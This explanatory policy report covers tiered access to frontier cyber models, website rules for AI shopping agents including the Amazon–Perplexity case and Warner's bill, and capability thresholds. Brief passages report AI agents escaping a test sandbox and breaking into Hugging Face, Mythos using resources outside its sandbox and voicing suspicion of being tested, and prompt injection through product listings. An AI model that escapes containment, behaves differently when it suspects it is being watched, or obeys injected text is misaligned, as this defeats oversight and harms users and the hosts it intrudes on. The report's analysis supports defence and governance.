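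Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers some evidence that the number of flaws left to find can shrink. Its engineer Brian Grinstead says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs. He also says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, roughly doubled its predecessor's results. A more capable model can therefore find more flaws after the search seemed nearly finished, so defenders need a new head start each time.

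The argument also depends on people installing the repairs. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so a clinic that updates its software six months late may be worse off in the meantime. To measure how many attacks a head start prevents, researchers would have to compare break-ins at admitted organisations with those at similar organisations that had to wait, not just count the flaws found.

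### Choosing whom to admit

Anthropic first chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do. Project Glasswing began on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. An attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

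This criterion makes good use of a small number of places, because a repair to a widely used operating system also protects a hospital outside the programme. But it doesn't protect the hospital from mistakes in how its own network is set up, which someone has to look for locally. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 members in June would have been 0.1% of them.

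OpenAI gave more weight to verifying users than to their importance. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave users more capable tools as they passed stricter checks. In April the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI was still selective with its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it initially limited to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, according to Axios.

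The two approaches have since moved closer together. In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a wider effort called Daybreak, into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of its own to applicants. It moved existing Glasswing members into the highest tier, but new applicants for that tier must show what they cannot do in the one below. Running critical infrastructure is not enough on its own to qualify.

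### What each tier unlocks

The table shows the arrangements in November 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them. Red teams attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to test them.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
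| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more general models, and specialised cyber models |

A tier's name can suggest more access than the tier provides. OpenAI's models have two layers of protection against misuse. Separate safeguards screen requests from outside the model, and the model has also learned in training to refuse some of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, Daybreak Blue removed the outer layer and left the training in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models went along with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing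 a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue access was almost the same as no special access. The test measures willingness, not skill, and provides little evidence about the more routine defensive tasks for which OpenAI designed Blue. In one test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best under the standard step limit, ahead of the specialised model.

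OpenAI's newest general models have widened the gap between the tiers. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level of cyber ability, is available to ordinary users and Blue members with the same standard safeguards, and only Red members get fewer refusals. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue members who want fewer refusals therefore have to use an older model, although OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to them.

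Red members now need separate approval to use a specialised model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November. The model is trained to find exploitable flaws while keeping to the scope that a researcher sets.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic gives different groups different versions of the same model. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 except for its more permissive safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Their November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model.

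When someone sends Fable a request, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check it for high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most kinds of biology research. If they flag the request, an older model answers instead of Fable. In version 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Vetted users of Mythos face fewer of these blocks in the fields Anthropic has approved them for.

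This design gives the public nearly all of the model's general ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. But the access control is only as strong as the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them can use the restricted abilities without being vetted.

The classifiers also block legitimate work. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June, its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). In early testing of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks alone can't show that, because a weaker filter would also block less.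 To check this, a regulator would need to know how many known misuse attempts each version catches.

Developers can also withhold the model and provide only its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. Since August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos scans their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security companies, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Approved companies use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf, without giving those customers access to the models.

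### Checking identity and purpose

Identity is easier to check. Individuals who apply for Anthropic's Defense Access may need to provide a government photo ID and a live selfie, and organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also verifies identity and requires individuals to be adults with a paid plan.

Purpose is harder to establish, because a criminal can also claim to be doing defensive work. Anthropic therefore asks applicants for Red Team Access to show a record that would be hard to fake. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, work order or client reference. This route keeps the tier open to small firms,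 but they must provide more evidence than accredited firms, and those less than a year old cannot use it.

Some of the checks rely on the applicant's word. Organisations have to "attest" that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and, at least every seven days, replace the keys that let software use the model. An attestation gives the developer grounds to expel a member who lied, but it does not prevent lying. A regulator could ask for random audits, which would place little burden on honest applicants.

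### What a 95% accurate check does

Even a good check lets some malicious applicants through and refuses some legitimate ones. Suppose a programme has 100,000 applicants, of whom 100 are malicious. The check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Get in | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
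| Receive a refusal | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |

About 98% of the refusals go to legitimate applicants, because they outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. Wrongly refusing even a small share of them produces far more refusals than correctly refusing most of the malicious ones. The check is still useful because it cuts the share of malicious users from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 19,000 members.

A stricter check might stop 99% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 20% of legitimate ones. It would let in only one malicious user, but it would refuse 19,980 legitimate applicants. Keeping out four more malicious users would mean 14,985 more wrongful refusals, or about 3,750 for each malicious user stopped. That could be worthwhile if a single malicious user might shut down a power grid, but it would not be for a tool that mostly explains how a piece of malware works. The best argument for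 tiers is that they let a developer screen strictly only where the possible damage is greatest.

Wrongful refusals can leave defenders without help during an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that the responders could not use frontier models and that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. But Blue would help only teams that had joined before the attack or could join within hours. Anthropic's target for Defense Access applications is a quick two days, but a team under attack would need access sooner.

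### Hearing appeals

Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one. Suppose everyone refused by the invented programme applies once more, and the check's errors are independent each time. About 4,745 of the 4,995 legitimate applicants would then get in, leaving about 250 without access. But the number of malicious applicants who get in would also double, from about five to about ten.

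Unlimited attempts would be much worse. By the formula for parallel attempts, a malicious applicant with a 5% chance of gaining access each time has a 51% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts, which would take about three months at one attempt a week.

Errors in an initial review and an appeal are unlikely to be independent. An honest small firm without certificates will probably fail twice for the same reason, while a criminal can return with a different stolen identity. Appeals should therefore require new evidence, and reviewers should compare each application with earlier refusals. Anthropic recommends reapplying when circumstances have changed or the evidence is stronger, but the same company receives the second application. An outside reviewer would be a better check on a developer that refuses a competitor or a critic.

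### Monitoring admitted users

Screening applicants does not stop accounts from changing hands later. If thieves took over one in every 1,000 legitimate accounts in the invented programme each year, they would gain about 95 accounts a year, 19 times the number of malicious applicants who passed the check. Beyond a certain point, a programme gains more from securing accounts than from stricter admission.

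Both developers have tightened account security. Individual Daybreak members must now have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, and can no longer sign in with a password. Anthropic will require users in all tiers to use login methods that resist fake sign-in pages from 15 December. Replacing software keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works.

Members may also share access deliberately. OpenAI forbids them to resell it or build it into products for customers. Anthropic counts users in its two higher tiers against a limit. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds the limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within it. The limit applies only to people, so it would not stop one approved tester from running hundreds of agents.

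Monitoring has to span many requests, because an attacker can break a forbidden task into steps that each seem innocent. To allow this, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default. Companies with sensitive data may object, and Anthropic is testing automated monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

Vetting users does not remove the need to limit what an agent can reach, because an agent can misbehave even when its user does not. The break-in at Hugging Face involved no malicious customer. Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but Help Net Security notes that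 the new model also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Widening and withdrawing access

Developers rarely say in advance what would justify wider access. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards that it had not yet developed. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that blocked the riskiest cyber work. The release was consistent with the earlier statement because Fable 5 did not offer the abilities in question, but outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the classifiers were good enough.

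On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but that the company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass protections. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains that Anthropic could not reliably enforce a rule about nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

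The government lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, and Fortune (2026) reported the worldwide return of Fable 5. For most of those 18 days, defenders who relied on Mythos had no access to it, even if they had done nothing wrong. Anyone who writes an access rule should check that the operator can verify the attribute it depends on, because a narrow rule that nobody can apply becomes a ban. An emergency power should also state who keeps access during the suspension and when the order expires.

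Access should widen once restricting it no longer achieves much. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If a freely downloadable model can do a task as well as the restricted one, refusing that task mainly hurts defenders. A programme could test each task for this every few months and move those that attackers can already do into a lower tier.

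### Who should make these decisions

Private companies that profit from selling the best tools currently decide which defenders get them. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have benefited from both developers' choices, as launch partners in Glasswing and partners in Daybreak. Each sells security products to organisations that may have no direct access to these tools.

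Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from the public and private sectors, might eventually take over large projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. The government's role adds some public oversight, but it may not reassure a power company in another country.

The criteria are only partly public. Anthropic lists in some detail the evidence it wants for Red Team Access. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but a small firm could not easily tell from this whether it qualifies. OpenAI does state that buying a contract does not guarantee access. Developers have more reason to keep their fraud detection methods secret than to hide the qualifications they expect.

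Small organisations have also waited longest. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos by 7 April, but individuals and small teams could not apply for direct access until 6 October. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, the first partners had a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months, while a small organisation admitted in October had roughly 2 to 8 months.

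The developers answer that small organisations can benefit without using the model themselves, by hiring an approved partner. Open-source projects may also receive help from a $35 million fund of Anthropic credits. These measures probably help a clinic with no security staff more than an account on Mythos would. They are less useful to a skilled independent researcher, or to an organisation that cannot afford the partner's fee.

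A government could test these replies without taking over admissions. It could require each programme to publish its criteria and, by applicant size and country, the median wait and the number of applications, refusals and successful reapplications. It could also submit test applications, some from real small firms and some with forged papers, to estimate how often programmes refuse legitimate applicants and admit fraudulent ones. Developers have not had to disclose either rate.

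## Deciding where a user's agent may act

An AI agent is of little use if the shops, banks and public services its user deals with block it. Websites mostly decide for themselves whether to admit agents. Some refusals protect customers, since an agent can leak card details or place unwanted orders, while others mainly protect the website's advertising or its own agent. A rule on access has to separate good reasons for refusing an agent from bad ones and specify what a website must show before it refuses.

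### How a website recognises an agent

An agent can work in the user's own browser, clicking through the same pages the user would see. It can also use a separate interface that the website's operator has built for software, so the operator knows it is dealing with a program. Agents in a browser are much harder to recognise.

A browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, with every page request. A website can block requests whose string names an agent, but a developer can give an agent the same string as an ordinary browser. The website then has to rely on indirect signs, such as click speed, pointer movement and network address. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, the address and login are the customer's, so the website may miss the agent or block a person who clicks quickly.

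Once a website has recognised an agent, it can restrict the agent without blocking it entirely. It can let the agent search but not pay, ask the customer to confirm each order, or limit the agent's requests per minute.

Signed identification is harder to fake than a user-agent string. The agent's developer creates two linked codes, called keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature for each request, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Only someone with the private key could have produced the signature, so the website learns which developer's agent sent the request. The signature can cover the website's address and the time, so someone who copies it cannot reuse it on another site or a day later. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, describes a way to do this.

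A signature identifies the developer, but it doesn't show that a customer sent the agent or what she allowed it to do. For that, the website needs a second credential, which the customer issues when she connects the agent to her account. It might allow orders of up to $100 for 30 days, and she should be able to cancel it at any time. Neither credential shows whether someone has tricked the agent. *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that systems for verifying an agent's identity and permissions do not yet exist at scale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

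A website that can recognise an agent can also block it, so honest developers who sign their agents' requests risk being refused access that an unsigned agent might get. A duty to identify agents will therefore work better if the same rule limits websites' grounds for refusing them.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

This problem is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company that makes a web browser called Comet. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

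Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated the objection after the launch. Perplexity decided not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

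Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge called the case close but sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The appeals court suspended her order almost immediately.

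On 4 August three appeals judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cancelled the order. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers and that the Assistant was her tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the customer's computer, not directly with Amazon's.

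Amazon had argued that the access was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Amazon relied on a 2016 decision in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed, without examining the point, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

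Amazon petitioned the full court to reconsider, complaining that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. According to Everything-PR, a public relations news site, the court refused on 10 September and the case went back to the district court.

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit anyone's agent. It concerns only a temporary order, and Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited it to the facts before them. Where the agent runs may matter a great deal. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the website directly. A court could follow the Perplexity ruling and still decide that Meta had accessed the website.

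### Why websites refuse agents

According to Stockopedia, Amazon cites security risks in its lawsuit. One such risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text it will read. A dishonest seller could write a product description that makes a visiting agent buy the most expensive model or reveal the customer's address. The website would receive what looked like an ordinary order from a logged-in customer.

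Honest mistakes can also be costly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and whose agent books one that is much more expensive than she expected. Existing rules on unauthorised payments do not clearly settle whether she, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's developer should bear the loss. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a software trade association, which said the August ruling left it unclear when the company behind an agent is responsible for its actions.

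Agents can also overload a website. Suppose a shop receives a million visits a day. People load 15 pages per visit, while agents load 300 because they compare far more products. If agents make 5% of the visits, they load 15 million pages a day, slightly more than people do, and total traffic is almost twice what it would be if people made every visit. At $0.0002 a page, each agent visit costs the shop 6 cents, which adds up to $3,000 a day.

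Lost advertising revenue may matter more to the shop than server load. If it loses 50 cents of advertising revenue each time an agent visits in place of a person, it loses $25,000 a day, over eight times the cost of the traffic. PYMNTS reports that fear of such losses has led some technology companies to object to outside agents. A small website that depends on advertising might have to close or start charging. A very large shop can raise its prices or its sellers' fees, so lost advertising is a weaker reason for it to object to agents. The customer may also have sent an agent to avoid the advertisements.

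### Why users want agents of their own

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and show users advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon did launch its own agents in 2025. PYMNTS reports that Amazon's chief executive has said he is open to outside agents, so the ban may be a bargaining position.

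A customer who can use only the shop's agent has to trust the shop to tell her when a rival is cheaper. Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that an independent agent could find better deals and get past dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they did not intend. It could do this for someone who lacks the time or skill to compare offers herself.

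Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) develop this argument in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect agents controlled by the dominant internet companies, or by firms trying to replace them, to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which users would control. Their proposals include public access to computing power and models that platforms do not own, common technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. It is a position paper and does not measure how much users would gain.

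By this reasoning, Perplexity's agent could compete with Amazon's without being an advocate for users, because it too could steer them towards whichever seller pays its developer. Opening websites to outside agents helps users only if those agents act in users' interests, which is why the main American proposal combines a right of access with duties to the user.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) and introduced it in the Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill had no co-sponsor at introduction (U.S. Senate, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee, so no platform has to comply with it yet.

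The draft covers online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. These can be shops, social networks, or personal finance and AI services. Their users would have the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software that a user has expressly authorised to act for her within set limits and can dismiss at any time. The agent could shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the user, but would have no access beyond hers.

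Platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents. If a platform connects its own agent, it would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent connection. Goodman compares this to the 1968 Carterfone decision, in which the American communications regulator required telephone companies to let customers attach their own devices to the network. A regional bank or a state benefits office would not have these duties, because it has too few customers.

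Agent providers, including people who run an agent only for themselves, would first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. This requirement might deter hobbyists who use open-weight models. The FTC could let providers vouch for their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. Depending on how the FTC wrote its rules, an agent might act for months before anyone independent checked it.

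Registered agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive:

- An agent must not benefit at its user's expense, cause her foreseeable harm or go against her instructions or reasonable expectations.
- It must protect her data and use it only for the service she asked for, never for advertising.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request.
- It must not pass her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission.

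Davis Wright Tremaine expects the limits on data to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions or other funding. Free agents could then become rarer, which would hurt people who can't pay.

Goodman doubts that anyone can easily verify an agent's loyalty, since even a well-meaning provider may not fully control its agent. Test purchases could reveal some kinds of disloyalty. Suppose a regulator gives a shopping agent 200 tasks and randomly selects 100 in which the best offer pays the provider a commission. If the agent picks the best offer in 90 of those tasks but only 60 of the others, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This test would not catch an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

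The draft also limits how platforms may refuse agents. A platform could turn away an agent whose provider has not registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn her consent. It could also set privacy and security standards if they address a real threat and it files them with the FTC for publication. If an agent fails those standards, the platform must report the reasons to the FTC and explain them to the provider. The provider then has 14 days to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC. The platform may keep the agent out during those 14 days. The draft doesn't set a deadline for deciding appeals or require the platform to tell the user why her agent stopped working.

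Platforms could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The shop in the earlier example could recover the $3,000 a day it spends on traffic, but probably not the $25,000 in lost advertising.

The bill would not resolve the dispute over Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not cover agents that control the user's browser, because it is written for agents that connect through a separate channel. A developer could presumably avoid registration by continuing to use the browser. The bill also leaves open who pays for an authorised agent's mistakes, and when an agent can commit its user to a contract.

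### European and British rules

Goodman compares the bill to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to make some of their services work with competitors' services. The Act's interoperability duties mainly concern operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging, and do not clearly oblige an online shop to let an outside agent place orders. Goodman also warns that the EU has found these duties hard to enforce against Apple and Meta. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition authority set interoperability requirements for individual firms it has designated as especially powerful.

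Banking is a closer precedent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, a bank must let a licensed outside company view a customer's online payment account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. The bank cannot require a contract with that company first. It may refuse access only for objectively justified and well-evidenced reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer before refusing if possible, or immediately afterwards if not, unless security or another law prevents this. It must also report the incident to the regulator. Britain has equivalent rules.

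The directive predates today's agents and covers only payment accounts, but it shows that a legislator can open a sensitive service to outsiders without giving up security checks. It also gives customers the notice that Warner's draft omits.

### Deciding whether to refuse an agent

A platform should start with the requested action, because an agent that is too risky to make payments may be safe enough to compare prices. It should then check who sent the agent, whether the customer has authorised the action, and whether there is evidence of a problem. The table combines parts of Warner's draft and the European banking rules into a procedure that a platform could adopt or a regulator could impose. The time limits are suggestions, except for the 14 days, which comes from the draft.

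| Reason for refusal | Evidence needed | Response | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the agent | Missing or invalid signature | Keep it out of accounts but allow public pages | Automatic message at once |
| The customer has not authorised the action | No valid credential for it | Refuse that action only | Ask the customer at once |
| Fraud or leaked data | Logged incidents, or a dispute rate clearly above that of similar human orders | Suspend the risky action, and block the agent if harm continues | Tell the customer, developer and regulator within a day, then allow 14 days to fix the fault |
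| Too many requests | Logs that show use above a published limit | Slow the agent, then charge for the extra cost | Publish limits 30 days ahead |
| The law requires the person to act herself | The legal provision | Refuse that step to every agent | Publish permanently |
| Lost advertising, or competition with the platform's own agent | None is sufficient on a large platform | Admit the agent | None |

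People who run their own agents should be able to register a key with their account, so that requiring a signature does not exclude users who are not backed by a company. Limits on how many agents each person may run need a separate decision.

When a platform judges an agent by its record, it should consider how often the agent has used the platform. Suppose customers dispute 0.5% of orders placed by people and 2% of orders placed by each of two agents. The first agent has placed 2,000 orders, and customers disputed 40 of them. At the human rate they would have disputed about 10, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second agent has placed 50 orders, and customers disputed one. Even at the human rate, there is a 22% chance of at least one dispute in 50 orders, so the platform has almost no evidence against this agent. A rule that suspends every agent with a dispute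 rate above 1% would suspend both, and would often shut out small developers by accident.

Developers also need to know what they must show to regain access. Suppose hidden text in a product listing has tricked an agent into revealing 12 customers' addresses. The shop suspends the agent's access to accounts the same day but lets it keep searching public pages. It tells the affected customers what happened and sends the developer the relevant logs. A week later, the developer presents a corrected version that resists the trick in all 50 tests. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because an agent that fails 6% of the time would still pass all 50 tests about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 tests without a failure. The shop could readmit the agent after it passes 50 tests, on the condition that customers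 confirm every order, and drop that condition after it passes 300.

Public services should be slower than private companies to refuse agents, because they have no advertising revenue to protect and people cannot go to a competitor for a disability benefit or a passport. A benefits office could let an agent fill in the form and upload documents, then require the applicant to check the answers and submit them herself. If the office blocks an agent just before a deadline, it should extend the deadline for everyone who relied on that agent.

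A platform that offers its own agent should put it through the same tests as outside agents and publish the results side by side. If the platform's agent fails a standard used to keep competitors out, the regulator has good grounds to overturn the platform's refusal to admit them.

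## Setting a capability threshold

A capability threshold imposes further duties or limits once a model or agent reaches a set level. This lets a platform act earlier than it could by judging an agent on its record, which requires the agent to have done something first. Whoever sets the threshold must choose what to measure, where to put the line, how to test for it, what happens when a model crosses it, and when to review the threshold. OpenAI faced most of these choices in 2026, when its model GPT-6 Astra reached the highest level in the company's own safety rules.

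### What to measure

The EU AI Act bases its threshold on training compute, and Illinois' SB 315 bases its threshold on the developer's revenue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on tests for specific dangerous abilities. Two research papers assess the agent itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how independently and persistently an agent acts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades how much of a job an agent can do alone and, separately, how much it is permitted to do.

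| Measure | Example of a line | When the result is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations | Before training | Gains from tools and from reasoning during use |
| Developer's size | $500 million in revenue | At any time | Capable agents from small companies |
| Dangerous capability | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | During and after training | Dangers that nobody tests for |
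| Agency or autonomy | Acting without approval for each step | Once the agent exists | Harm from obedient agents with malicious users |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. With 120 billion parameters, it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before spending anything, and a regulator can check it against the developer's computing bills.

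Compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The EU Act therefore only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, but may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act combines revenue with compute, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. OpenAI (2026) applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to meet both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A law can thus use revenue and compute to decide which developers have duties,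 while tests of dangerous capability determine what those duties require in practice.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended basing shared thresholds on another measure, perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the number. OpenAI did not propose a specific threshold.

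InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The comparison is hard partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might give a passage the same overall probability, and so predict it equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 5. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values.

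Any single score can hide uneven ability. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A general score would probably not have predicted this mix of strengths and mistakes. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding what developers must do afterwards.

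### Separating ability from permission

Zheng and colleagues, mostly at an ExxonMobil technology company, use one scale for what an agent can do and another for what its operator permits. Similarly, a company may require a new accountant to get a signature for large payments even though she could make them herself.

| Level | What the agent can do | What its operator may permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Do a single task each time a person calls it |
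| 2 | Reason and help people decide | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and complete a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit mistakes |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions within a policy, without routine human intervention |

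A reviewer first assesses the agent's ability, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. If the risk at that level is too high, the reviewer lowers the level until the risk is acceptable. If even level 1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the agent.

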